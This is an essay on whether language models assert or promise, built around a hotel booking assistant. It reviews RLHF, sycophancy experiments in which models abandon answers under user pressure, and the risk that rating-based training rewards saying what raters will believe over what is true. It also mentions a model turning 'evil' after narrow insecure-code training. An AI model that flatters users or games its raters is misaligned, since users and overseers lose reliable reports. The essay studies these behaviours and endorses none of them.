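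Leighton objects that such arguments build a contested theory into the definition of speaking. Grice's theory, for example, requires speakers to intend that their hearers recognise what they intend. A two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want" communicates without such a complicated intention. When a judge says "I hereby sentence you", the court's rules give the words their force, and the judge's private thoughts matter much less.

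These examples count against Grice more than against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who could require only a simpler intention, such as the two-year-old's intention to get the biscuit or the judge's intention to speak English. Leighton's better example is maps and diagrams, which have no intentions and can still be right or wrong about where a town is. A defender of intentions will say that the mapmaker had them, but so did the hotel manager who installed the assistant. The manager intended guests to read its sentences as ordinary English, although nobody at the hotel ever thought of the sentence "Room 12 is free". So even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about a model considered by itself, it doesn't follow that the guest's message is meaningless.

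### Make-believe at the front desk

Mallory agrees that chatbots' words are literally meaningless, since nearly every major theory of meaning implies it. Besides the arguments from intentions and from borrowed words, he describes an argument from conventions. Driving on the left is a convention because drivers could have agreed to drive on the right, while pumping blood isn't a convention because the heart has no alternative. If programs can't act differently either, they don't follow the conventions of a language. But Mallory also wants to explain why people who talk to chatbots aren't simply confused, and how they learn things from these conversations.

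His explanation uses Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. A doll is a prop in a game in which children are to imagine that it is a baby. An actor playing Brutus could use a banana as a dagger, even if the farmer who grew it never intended that use. Walton even allows that cracks in a rock might happen to spell out a story, which we could enjoy though nobody wrote it. A chatbot's output can likewise serve as a prop in a game in which we imagine that somebody is talking to us.

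We can also learn about the world from games like this. If a friend tells you that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you imagine Italy as a boot and learn where Crotone is. The hotel guest imagines a clerk telling her that Room 12 is free, and if the program is reliable, she can learn that it is.

Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that simple programs could cause delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks she was playing along. She could rationally imagine the program was intelligent while believing it wasn't.

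Williams and Bayne reply that Mallory's view puts chatbots too close to calculators. Mallory says the two don't differ deeply as speakers and that chatbots are just better props. He can partly answer the objection because he separates what goes on inside a network from what its text means. A parrot's brain may represent many things even though its squawks don't mean anything. Similarly, a chatbot could represent more internally than a calculator does, even if neither's output means anything.

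The guest who cancels her other booking is harder for Mallory to explain. Many guests don't know whether a person or a program is writing to them, so they aren't pretending anything. A guest who does know may still rely on the message completely. Mallory can say that she imagines the clerk and relies on the program's good record, but a good record supports only a prediction that she will get the room. If she thinks that somebody *owes* her the room, she isn't imagining the obligation, which on Mallory's account would have to be the hotel's.

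### How a model learns from ratings

Some philosophers think that whether a language model makes assertions depends on whether anybody can correct it the way people correct each other. Developers do something they describe as rewarding and penalising models.

1. The network processes a large amount of text. At each point it gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every word or piece of a word). A program compares these probabilities with the word that actually came next, then slightly changes the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, to make that word more probable.
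2. The developers repeat this with example conversations that show the kind of reply they want.
3. The network writes several replies to the same message, and people say which they prefer. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) describes crowd-workers who rank replies by how helpful, honest and harmless they are.
4. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each reply a score that predicts these preferences.
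5. The original network writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a program changes the weights so that replies with high scores become more probable. A penalty usually stops the network from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

In step 4, if reply A has score *a* and reply B has score *b*, a standard formula is:

- probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ)

Here e is about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of two points gives 88 per cent. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so it doesn't distinguish two excellent replies from two terrible ones. In step 3, an AI system can replace the human raters, a variant that *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) also examines. For some tasks, such as writing code, an ordinary program can check the answer instead.

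Developers typically don't change a model's weights after training. If a guest complains, her message becomes part of the text the model responds to, so it can affect the rest of the conversation, but it won't affect the weights unless the developer uses it to train a later version.

### Is a low score a sanction?

Butlin and Viebahn argue that a speaker must meet two requirements to be capable of assertion. Its output must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that the output is *supposed* to be true, and those who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it. A network trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, because its output is supposed only to be probable. Butlin and Viebahn accept that models also trained for correctness, or for "groundedness" (keeping to what their sources support), may have a descriptive function. They still deny that these models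 can assert anything, because nobody can sanction them.

As Williams and Bayne explain, Butlin and Viebahn's idea of a sanction has three parts: other people keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker. We can easily keep track of how often a chatbot is right. Training on ratings may also make it sensitive to people's judgements of its credibility. But they see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. That would probably require it to be conscious, or to care about something in itself or its surroundings.

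They defend this last condition with the example of a thermometer that has a feedback button. People press the button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. We can track its credibility, and it responds when we lower its rating. But nobody would say it asserts that the room is 20 degrees, or that pressing the button holds it to account.

*If God Looked Into AIs* (Sambrotta, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion from Brandom's account of inference. On this account, understanding a word means mastering the rules for reasoning with it, and learners master rules by being open to correction. For example, we blame a roommate who eats our leftovers partly so that he won't do it again. Sambrotta thinks we can't correct machines in this way, because they can't appreciate anything as punishment or reward.

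Training might be a sanction even if it only changes a model's dispositions. Scolding a clerk changes his dispositions too, and on Sellars's account trainers shape a child's habits long before she understands the rules they are enforcing. If training on ratings is different, it must lack something that a manager's scolding has.

Someone who scolds the clerk tells him that he did something wrong. A rater who has to choose the better of two replies might think that both are false, or that both are fine. Her choice then expresses a preference without treating either reply as incorrect. But if she is instructed to mark down false statements, she treats some replies as incorrect, so some ratings are assessments in Brandom's sense.

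What a rater assesses also matters. Suppose she reads "Room 12 is free, and I will hold it until six" and gives it high marks for helpfulness. She never finds out whether the room was held, so her rating rewards the model for making promises whether or not it keeps them. A developer could fix this by running a simulated booking until six and lowering the score if the room had been given to someone else. The training would then select for keeping promises, much as natural selection favoured bees whose dances led to food.

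Even ratings for honesty don't settle which rule the model acquires. Hattiangadi objected to Brandom that a pattern of punishments fits many norms, and here the problem is practical. If raters reward the replies they believe, their ratings fit both "say what is true" and "say what the rater will take to be true". The two rules call for the same replies unless the rater is mistaken. Millikan would ask which rule explains why some replies succeeded, but her question doesn't favour honesty, since false replies that raters believed scored just as high as true ones. Replacing the rater with a program that checks the answers only changes the second rule to "say what will pass the check".

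A clerk who is being scolded also knows it, or can find out. The standard training method uses the score to calculate changes to the model's weights, and the model doesn't receive the score as a message to which it can reply. A later model has better dispositions as a result, but nobody has challenged a speaker and waited for an answer, just as nobody does when pressing the thermometer's button.

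Suppose a hotel's AI assistant tells a guest that a room is free, and she writes back, "You said it was free, but there's a man in the bed." She is telling the assistant what is wrong and expects a reply. It may defend its claim, withdraw it or find her another room. If it responds badly, she may stop believing it, and the manager may stop letting it confirm bookings. Brandom allows that losing this kind of status can be a sanction in itself. The best argument that people sanction language models therefore rests on what users and managers do, rather than on training, which matters mainly because it makes the model able to respond.

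Butlin and Viebahn would answer that losing the right to confirm bookings is no sanction if the assistant has nothing to lose by it. The thermometer example supports this less than it seems to. As Williams and Bayne point out, the thermometer also can't explain or defend its readings, has no abstract representations that resemble beliefs, and can't switch from stating facts to asking questions. If it had all these abilities, it would be less obvious that it asserts nothing. The example would show that interests are necessary for assertion only if they were the only thing the thermometer lacked.

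Williams and Bayne add that losing credibility isn't bad for toddlers in any robust sense either. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that toddlers at least have interests, including an interest in being listened to. But the condition would then be much weaker, since it would require a speaker only to have interests, not to value her reputation for telling the truth. This weaker condition would need a new defence, because it isn't clear why a speaker who can give reasons and admit mistakes must also have interests to make a claim. It is clearer why someone would need interests to deserve punishment.

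On balance, feedback training makes a model's output subject to norms in the same sense that a clock is. The output ought to be a certain way, and people work to make it so. The training doesn't by itself make the model answerable for what it says.

### Would the same argument exclude children?

A popular objection is that language models merely learn the statistics of text. "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" gives a more careful version, which Sambrotta (2026) explains and defends in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*. It holds that models conform to patterns of good inference without following norms of inference, and that treating this conformity as norm-following is the mistake Brandom calls regularism. On this view, rating and correction make the model conform more closely to these patterns, but the result is still a set of probabilities for words, so a chatbot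 that gives reasons or takes something back is only simulating assertion.

Sambrotta adds that a chatbot's claims are "degenerate speech acts". According to the philosopher J. L. Austin, a speech act can fail because some condition for it is missing. For example, a wedding ceremony doesn't marry the couple if the officiant has no authority, even if everyone says the right words. Sambrotta thinks that a chatbot's claim has the form of an assertion but lacks an agent who could take on the commitment.

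Like language models, children learn from statistical patterns in language. In 1996 the psychologists Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-old babies two minutes of unbroken, made-up speech. Afterwards the babies could distinguish the "words" in it from other strings of syllables, using only how often one syllable followed another. Learning from such patterns therefore doesn't by itself disqualify a speaker from making assertions, since people learn from them too.

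The article's defenders can agree, because their argument depends on what else happens to a child. Adults tell her that she is right or wrong and treat her as committed to what she said. Sambrotta concludes that the child comes to respond to norms of inference, whereas a model responds only to "statistical norms" about which words go together.

But somebody has to show that this is the right description of the model. Suppose an assistant never writes "Room 12 is free" after "Somebody is staying in Room 12". Its behaviour fits both a rule about which sentences tend to occur together and a rule that the two claims are incompatible. Kripke's sceptic would say that behaviour doesn't show which rule the assistant is following, and would say the same about a child. Sambrotta might appeal to how developers trained the assistant. But predicting the next word is only what step 1 rewards, and to do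 it well at the end of a long story about a hotel, a network may have to keep track of which rooms are occupied.

Williams and Bayne cite evidence about what happens inside these networks. Marks and Tegmark (2024) found patterns of internal activity in Meta's Llama models that tracked whether a statement was true. Shifting the activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true, or true ones as false. Todd and colleagues (2023) found internal states that represented tasks, such as translating into Spanish, and could make a model start or stop a task by altering those states. Other researchers urge caution about reading beliefs into such results, and none of the results shows that a model has committed itself to anything. But they do make it harder to maintain that a model contains only facts about which words occur together.

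Children and language models still differ in important ways. Rakoczy and Tomasello (2009) found that young children already have a rudimentary grasp of the norms for making claims. Adults can treat a toddler's noises as claims partly because she is learning to make them. She can also remember today that she was told yesterday that the animal was a rhinoceros. An assistant that apologises to one guest starts afresh with the next unless its developers give it a memory. But developers can add one, and the argument about statistics gives no reason to discount it.

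Sambrotta's position has a further difficulty. In 2023 he drew on Wittgenstein to argue that following a rule doesn't depend on anything inside the speaker. In 2026 he adds that a machine's behaviour can't establish that it understands. If neither its workings nor its behaviour can show that it has joined the practice, it is hard to see what could. He can reply that it depends on whether others could properly hold the machine accountable, and he expects that future systems might qualify. But he thinks we can't hold present systems accountable because they can't appreciate punishment. His argument then rests on interests, like Butlin and Viebahn's, and the point about statistics adds little to it.

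### Speaking by degrees

Williams and Bayne think that assertion, like walking, has borderline cases. A toddler who takes a few wobbly steps is neither clearly walking nor clearly not walking. Similarly, when a toddler is asked what she did today and says "zoo!", her parents understand that she went to the zoo, but she may have only a vague idea of what a zoo is and little idea of what her parents already know. Williams and Bayne call this a *proto-assertion*, which has some of the features of an assertion, or has them only partly.

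They argue that chatbots are in a similar position, though for different reasons. Critics say that a chatbot can't understands words such as "red" because it has never seen anything, but a blind person partly understands "red" by knowing what follows from calling something red, and many current systems process images as well as text. Critics also say that chatbots lack beliefs and intentions, but the experiments on internal activity suggest that chatbots may have states that play some of the same roles. Studies up to 2024 found that models' ability to reason about other people's minds broke down easily. This would matter less for proto-assertion, which requires only some sensitivity to what a listener knows. Chatbots mostly follow the norms for making claims, and some respond well to correction.

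Green and Michel had already objected that nobody asserts or promises to a degree. The objection has some force, because a guest who has lost her room wants to know whether anyone owed it to her, and "partly" is an odd answer. Williams and Bayne can reply that the *abilities* come in degrees even if each completed assertion doesn't. We also give speakers different amounts of authority. Parents take a four-year-old's word about whether the cat is in the garden but not about which road leads to the hospital. A hotel could similarly treat its assistant as able to vouch for which rooms are free tonight but not for whether the roof is safe.

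Leighton distinguishes two kinds of ability where Williams and Bayne see differences of degree. *Norm-sensitivity* is the capacity to track a language's norms and adapt to them, and *norm-responsibility* is the capacity to own one's commitments and be accountable for them. A model that outputs "Paris is the capital of France" will also support the inference that Paris is in France, reject the claim that the capital is Lyon, and adjust when someone corrects it. Leighton therefore counts models as real participants in linguistic practice, but thinks they entirely lack norm-responsibility.

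An assistant that changes its answer when a guest says the room is taken is sensitive to norms. To be responsible, it would have to treat the message it sent at noon as *its own* commitment when a better offer arrives at five. This distinction explains how a program could be so good at conversation and still not be bound by what it says. It is less clear how to tell when a program has become responsible. Leighton bases his verdict partly on how the models work, and a description of statistical learning indeed includes nothing about owning a commitment, but neither does a description of neurons.

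Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, looked for ownership in a single answer from Anthropic's Claude. He treated the answer as a set of commitments, pressed the model to restate its view in moral terms, and then asked it to suppose a finding that contradicted one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view but, in his judgement, did not cleanly own what it withdrew. One conversation is weak evidence about language models in general, and larger experiments measure consistency better. The case does suggest that a critic might check whether the model says which earlier claim it is giving up and then stops relying on it.

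The philosopher Pete Wolfendale takes an intermediate view in reply to critics who follow Searle. He says that models are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it", a phrase that Belshaw used as the title of a blog post. A chatbot does more in the game than a ball does in football, since people can accept its statements, challenge them and reason from them. It may be more like a chess program that suggests moves to a player. The suggestions are good or bad by the rules of chess, though only the player wins or loses. The hotel would be the player in this comparison, but a chess player decides whether to make each suggested move, while the hotel lets its assistant write to guests and block rooms without asking anyone.

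Marsili proposes that we stop looking for a single answer to whether machines make assertions. There are several conceptions of assertion, and a machine's statements satisfy them to different degrees, which would explain why people are inclined to say both yes and no. This is plausible for the word "assertion", but it doesn't resolve the guest's complaint, which depends on the conception that holds a speaker accountable for what she says.

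### Understanding without feeling

If meaning depends on inference, a system trained only on text may be at less of a disadvantage. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory of meaning suits these models well, partly because it doesn't start from the idea that words stand for things. Ryan Simonelli, in "Sapience without sentience" (2026), uses inferentialism to argue that language models could understand what they say without being conscious. On this view, they could have what Brandom calls sapience, the ability to grasp concepts, because having a concept means mastering the inferential role of a word, and training on text could in principle be enough for that.

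A model might learn in this way that whatever is scarlet is red and that a free room has nobody staying in it. Simonelli doesn't claim that every existing chatbot has managed this. Sambrotta replies that grasping concepts also requires being accountable, and that models aren't accountable to anyone. The two are partly talking about different things. Someone can know what follows from "I have promised to hold Room 12" without feeling any obligation to hold it, just as a historian can fully understand a code of honour without living by it. But the historian has commitments of her own, and inferentialists disagree about whether anything could master inferences without having some commitments.

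Marchettoni (2025) argues that, on Brandom's account, a program belongs in the space of reasons if it can give reasons for what it says and ask others for theirs. He argues that the complexity of neural networks is no obstacle. This answers Heinrichs and Knell's worry about systems whose workings nobody can check, since we accept a clerk's reasons without inspecting her brain. But it leaves open whether a given chatbot is actually giving and asking for reasons or, as Sambrotta would say, simulating the practice.

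Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever make the strongest claims for machines. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they suggest that theories of assertion are too closely tied to the details of human life, and that a more general theory might fit machines. Williams and Bayne reply that somebody would first have to produce that theory and show that it is better than the existing ones. In "Going Whole Hog" (2025), Cappelen and Dever instead begin with ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions and makes suggestions. They argue that answering a question normally requires knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and acting requires intention. They conclude that such models have beliefs, desires and intentions in the full sense, and they set consciousness aside. If a critic points out that models make things up or plan badly, they reply that people do too.

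Cappelen and Dever's argument is only as strong as the observations it starts from, such as "ChatGPT answered my question". Mallory would say that this is true only within a game of make-believe, so nothing about belief follows from it. Cappelen and Dever deny that people who say such things are pretending or speaking loosely, and most people would surely describe themselves the same way. But people also say that a thermostat "thinks" it is cold, so ordinary speech can't settle the question alone. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) suggests that if models think at all, they probably do so only by association, as the smell of sun cream may bring the sea to mind. Such a model would have thoughts but no reasons for them, so by Brandom's standard it would not yet be making claims.

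If Cappelen and Dever are right, the assistant believes that Room 12 is free and intends to hold it. That would be much of what it takes for "Room 12 is free" to be an assertion. It would be weaker evidence of a promise, because a clerk can intend to hold a room without owing it to anyone. The guest would still need to know whether the assistant has taken on an obligation to her that remains even if its intentions change.

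The table sets out what each view requires and what might lead its defenders to a different verdict.

| View | Condition it sets | Do present models meet it? | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is meaningless (Hattiangadi and Schoubye) | Intentions of the kind that give words literal meaning | No | Good evidence of such intentions, or a successful theory of meaning without them |
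| We only make believe that chatbots talk (Mallory) | Intentions, conventions that the speaker follows, and suitable causal links to the world | No | Systems that have these, or other strong reasons to treat them as speakers |
| The output simulates assertion (Sambrotta) | Responding to norms of inference as norms, and undertaking commitments | No | Systems that people could properly hold accountable |
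| Models can't assert because nobody can sanction them (Butlin and Viebahn) | A descriptive function, and being open to sanctions that are bad for the speaker | Some may have the function, but none is open to sanctions | Consciousness, or caring about something that lost credibility would harm |
| Chatbots make proto-assertions (Williams and Bayne) | Some of the understanding, attitudes, social awareness and responsiveness to norms that full assertion needs | Yes, in part | Fuller versions of these abilities, or evidence that the partial ones are missing |
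| Models respond to norms without owning them (Leighton) | Norm-sensitivity to participate, and norm-responsibility to be a responsible speaker | They have norm-sensitivity only | A model that treats its claims as commitments for which it is accountable |
| Models are in the game without strictly playing it (Wolfendale) | Being a player in one's own right | No, though their output counts as part of the game | A model that makes moves on its own account |
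| Sapience is possible without sentience (Simonelli) | Mastery of the inferential roles of words | Possibly | Systematic failures to draw or respect ordinary inferences |
| Models have beliefs and intentions as we do (Cappelen and Dever) | Really answering questions and making suggestions | Yes | A good argument that they only appear to do these things |

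## Do language models keep to what they say?

A speaker who makes a claim shouldn't deny it a minute later for no reason, and one who promises to hold a room until six should still be holding it at five. Since 2023 researchers have run many experiments on whether language models stand by their claims. To count the failures, we first have to decide who made the claim or promise.

### The network, the conversation or the character

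If a hotel's AI assistant promises Room 12 to two guests in separate chats, whether it has contradicted itself depends on whether the speaker is the trained network, the conversation, or the character that the network presents to guests. A single clerk who made both promises would have contradicted herself. If two clerks had each made one of the promises without talking to each other, neither would have contradicted herself, though the hotel would still have double-booked the room.

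The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that we talk to virtual entities tied to "conversation-based memory threads". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that a thread is a series of computational steps, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. The hardware can change between steps. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a conversation that moves from a server in New York to one in Texas and then to one in California, while each server also handles other people's chats. It would be strange to attribute a promise made in that conversation to the Texas server.

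Beckmann and Butlin also report that Chalmers rejects the network because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves so differently in different contexts that no one set of beliefs fits it. For promises, the lack of change matters most. The network is the same after writing "I will hold it until six" as it was before, and at the same moment it may be in use at a rival hotel or generating a villain's lines for a novelist. Chalmers compares the choice with the television series *Severance*, in which people have one self at work and another at home. If the work self promises a colleague a lift on Saturday, the home self doesn't know about it.

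The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that even a conversation is too loosely connected to be a speaker, since only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also stores internal results for each word and uses them selectively in later steps, which creates further links between steps. Meta's Llama 3 70B uses 64,000 of these links to predict the next word after 100 words of context (8 "heads" in each of 80 layers, for each earlier word). This is a much richer connection than a transcript. But a provider can delete the stored results and recompute them from the transcript, as long as the network is the same. A promise made in the conversation would survive the deletion, so it doesn't seem to depend on those links.

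If the hotel switches to a different network at three o'clock, the new network continues the conversation from the old transcript, so Chalmers's thread continues. Beckmann and Butlin lean towards identifying the speaker with one network's part in one conversation, and on that view a new speaker takes over.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) suggest in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* that a chatbot is playing a part. They add that it keeps open a range of characters that fit the text so far, rather than settling on one in advance, and that the range narrows as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it. When she gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If she asks it to generate that reply again, it sometimes names a different object that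 also fits, so it never had one in mind.

The hotel's assistant could do the same with rooms. Suppose it writes, "I have chosen a room for you and will tell you the number when you arrive." If we generate its next message twice, we may get Room 9 and then Room 14, which means it had not chosen a room at noon. "I will hold Room 12" avoids this problem because the number is in the text. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a chatbot could also write its choice down where the user can't see it, and the hotel's assistant could do this in the hotel's database. The character the model is playing is harder to write down, because the conversation at noon may fit both a scrupulous clerk and one who would sell the room for twice the price.

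Later research suggests that characters are more stable than this. Beckmann and Butlin cite experiments in which developers trained a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code, and the model then behaved like an "evil" character in unrelated conversations. Other researchers have found directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously the idea that the speaker is a character, either within one conversation or across all of a network's conversations. Congdon objects that a single prompt, such as an instruction to act as a villain, can reverse a chatbot's apparent beliefs, and doubts that such changeable states count as beliefs. Chalmers speaks only of "quasi-beliefs", which any system has if we can interpret its behaviour as showing beliefs, including a robot vacuum cleaner with a map.

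The same events count as different kinds of failure depending on who the speaker is.

| What happens | If the network is the speaker | If the conversation is the speaker | If the character is the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant promises Room 12 to two guests in separate chats | One speaker made conflicting promises | Two speakers made one promise each | One speaker made conflicting promises |
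| The hotel installs a new network at three, and it reads the chat and lets the room to someone else | The speaker that promised didn't let the room | One speaker broke its promise | One speaker broke its promise |
| A guest tells the assistant to play a pirate, and the pirate denies holding any room | One speaker contradicted itself | One speaker contradicted itself | Two speakers disagree |

A hotel guest who opens a new chat at five will assume the assistant knows about her room. She expects the character the hotel presents, together with any records it can consult, to keep its word. Experimenters usually study single conversations, so their results can show that a model changes its answer within a chat, but not whether the same character would contradict itself when talking to someone else.

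### A measure, and how to change the score

We can measure how well a system keeps to a statement by listing some variations in the circumstances, working out what the statement requires in each, and checking whether the system does it:

- robustness = variations in which the system does what its statement requires ÷ variations tested

This is the same counterfactual robustness as the eight-bit adder's, except that the system's own statement determines which behaviour we test. Suppose the hotel's engineers simulate 200 afternoons. Each begins with the assistant's message at noon and then continues in one of five ways.

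| What happens after noon | Afternoons | Room 12 still free for the guest at six |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else asks for a room | 80 | 80 |
| Someone asks for any available room | 60 | 57 |
| Someone offers twice the price for Room 12 | 20 | 8 |
| Someone falsely says that the first guest has cancelled | 20 | 5 |
| Someone asks for Room 12 in a new chat | 20 | 10 |

The assistant kept the room on 160 of the 200 afternoons, so its robustness is 80 per cent. Without the quiet afternoons, which hardly test it, the figure is 67 per cent. On the last three rows alone it is 38 per cent.

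A guest can estimate her chance of getting the room by weighting each row by how often that situation occurs. If 70 per cent of afternoons are quiet, someone asks for any room on 28 per cent, and the rest bring higher offers (1 per cent), false reports (0.5 per cent) or requests in new chats (0.5 per cent), her chance is about 97 per cent. A swindler who plans to report a false cancellation will care more about the figure of 5 in 20. All of these scores are calculated correctly, and they describe the same assistant.

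We also have to decide what the statement requires. Suppose the engineers add 20 afternoons on which the first guest cancels at four, and the assistant then lets the room on 15 of them. If the message required the room to stay empty until six whatever happened, the assistant failed on those 15 afternoons, and its overall score falls to 75 per cent. If the cancellation released the assistant from what it had said, it did nothing wrong on any of the 20, and its score rises to 82 per cent. The second reading is obviously better, but we know that from our understanding of promises, not from a simulation.

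The score also depends on whether we treat the network or the hotel's whole system as the speaker. Suppose that on six of the eight afternoons when the room was kept despite a higher offer, the network tried to sell it and a database lock stopped the sale. (A lock that acts only when it's needed resembles Martin's electro-fink.) The whole system kept the room eight times out of 20, but the network acted as promised only twice. The guest can rely on the first figure, but the second measures how often the model keeps its word.

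A system can also improve its score by committing to less. "I'll see what I can do about Room 12" is almost impossible to violate, so a high score means little unless we know how much the system's statements require of it. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, compared 150 argumentative texts by people with 75 by models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models' texts contained twice as many phrases that sound hesitant without specifying a doubt, and more rhetoric relative to the evidence they gave. These were essays on set questions, so a booking assistant may not write the same way.

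### Giving way under challenge

The most common experiment asks a model a question, challenges its answer without giving a reason, and records whether the answer changes. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model changes its answer to please the user. An early example, *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023), tested ten models on seven classification tasks with five challenges, in 67,640 conversations. On average, the models changed 46 per cent of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17 per cent. The challenge "Are you absolutely certain about that?" changed 24 per cent of answers, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" changed 57 per cent.

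These models are now old, and the experiment had no control. A model that answered at random would also change its answer often, even if nobody challenged it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, controlled for this by replaying each conversation with the challenge deleted. If a model changes its answer in 5 of 100 conversations without the challenge and in 30 of 100 with it, the challenge has an effect of 25 percentage points. They ran about 760,000 of these replays on eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

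In the main test, a model judged whether the narrator of each of 240 short stories had done something wrong. A user then either stated the opposite opinion or expressed doubt without giving an opinion. The effects for four of the models, in percentage points, show how much this difference mattered.

| Model | User is fairly confident of the opposite view | User mildly doubts the answer |
|---|---|---|
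| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models' ranking by how well they stood up to opinions was almost unrelated to their ranking by how well they stood up to doubts. Across ten models the average correlation between the rankings was −0.01, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. So which of these models best keeps to what it says depends on the kind of challenge. The rankings were more alike when the models had to answer yes or no, but the challenges then also made the models more inclined to say "no", whichever way round the question was.

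Models were swayed more when they were less sure to begin with. Huang and Zhang asked each model about each story 21 times and checked whether its answers agreed. An opposing opinion had an effect about 40 points larger where the answers were mixed than where they all agreed. Sonnet 5 gave way almost every time on the ten stories where it was most divided. It also gave way on some stories where all 21 of its answers had agreed, with an average effect of 17.5 points. Claude Opus 5 didn't change its answers in either case.

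An unsure speaker may reasonably be easier to persuade, and moral stories have no answer key. A change of mind can also be justified. A clerk who has said that Room 12 is free ought to take it back when she finds somebody in the bed. *Who Flips?* (2026) describes a benchmark by Saadat and Nemzer that separates justified revisions from unjustified ones, which a count of changed answers can't do. An assistant that has said "Room 12 is free" is obliged, when a guest doubts it, to check the reservation table, defend the claim if the table supports it and withdraw it otherwise.

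Huang and Zhang tested something close to this with arithmetic. They gave six models a small program that updates two numbers over several rounds, and asked whether one of the numbers would end up past a threshold. When nobody challenged it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its working in only 15 per cent of its replies. Under four of the six polite challenges, it showed working in 70 to 91 per cent of its replies, and 85 to 94 per cent of those replies ended with the right answer. It gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when a user stated the opposite view. When it replied to this challenge without showing any working, it changed its answer 98 per cent of the time.

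Sonnet 4.6 responded to doubt roughly as someone who has made a claim should, and Haiku 4.5 did not. An ordinary flip rate would not show this difference if the two models changed the same number of answers.

### Room to check

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, found much less self-correction. He asked small open models factual questions and then had the user ask again, agree, say the answer was wrong, or supply another answer. The models shifted toward answers the user supplied, whether correct or merely plausible. Saying an answer was wrong without supplying another made them waver on correct answers but hardly ever led them to fix wrong ones.

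Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 wrong answers that it repeated when asked again. Asking up to three more times corrected two of them, and asking in a fresh chat corrected none. When the user stated the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the phrasing. If the model had only been sticking to its earlier words, it should have been able to answer differently in a fresh chat. It made the same mistakes, so they seem to belong to the network rather than to the conversation.

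Two differences may explain why Sonnet 4.6 corrected itself and Tran's models didn't. First, a sum can be worked out again, but thinking harder won't recover a forgotten fact such as who painted a picture. Second, Tran's models had little room to think because he often told them to answer briefly. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) also reports that how much a model may say before answering determines whether a challenge leads mainly to giving way or to self-correction, and that even an uninformative challenge can help a model that has room to reason. Laban and colleagues limited replies to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the median reply to a challenge was 36 words long. The short replies may therefore explain part of the weakness they found.

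The hotel can easily give its assistant a way to check its claims. If a guest doubts that Room 12 is free, the assistant can look at the reservation table again, which is better evidence than the network's memory. But Tran found that checking has risks too. When he gave models a sentence from a search, it corrected persistent errors if it contained the right answer. If it didn't, it corrected few of them and in the worst case turned 70 per cent of the correct answers into wrong ones. An assistant that consults last week's table may therefore abandon a true claim.

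Models also differ widely even when they are about the same size. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small open models on exam questions. A challenge with no content changed 0.8 per cent of answers from Google's Gemma 2, 10.7 per cent from Mistral's model and 38.6 per cent from Meta's Llama 3.1. All three changed their answers more often when the user disagreed over several rounds than when the user disagreed once. A score from a single challenge may therefore overstate how well a model keeps to its claims in a long conversation.

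### Do the stated reasons make a difference?

If a clerk says she can't offer Room 12 because she is holding it for someone, she implies that she would offer it if the hold were gone. If the hold is lifted and she invents another excuse, the hold wasn't her reason. We can test a language model's explanation the same way, by changing the circumstance it mentions and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

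Huang and Zhang tested whether a model's reasons help it to keep its answer. They inserted text into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, sometimes only a verdict and sometimes a verdict with an argument that the same model had written. Adding the argument reduced the effect of a user's opposing opinion by only 3.1 points on average. Text of the same length that claimed careful thought but contained no argument produced much of the same reduction, so for most of these models the appearance of careful thought seems to have mattered more than the argument itself.

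On arithmetic problems, challenges moved Sonnet 4.6 by only 4 to 6 points when its earlier reply contained a full and correct calculation, compared with 17 to 32 points when the reply gave just the number and the verdict. A calculation with a mistake also made the model stick more firmly to its wrong answer when questioned, though it still found the mistake fairly often. A repetition with new problems did not clearly show the effect for correct calculations. Reasons may have a stronger effect when the model can check them step by step, but these results cover only one model and one kind of problem.

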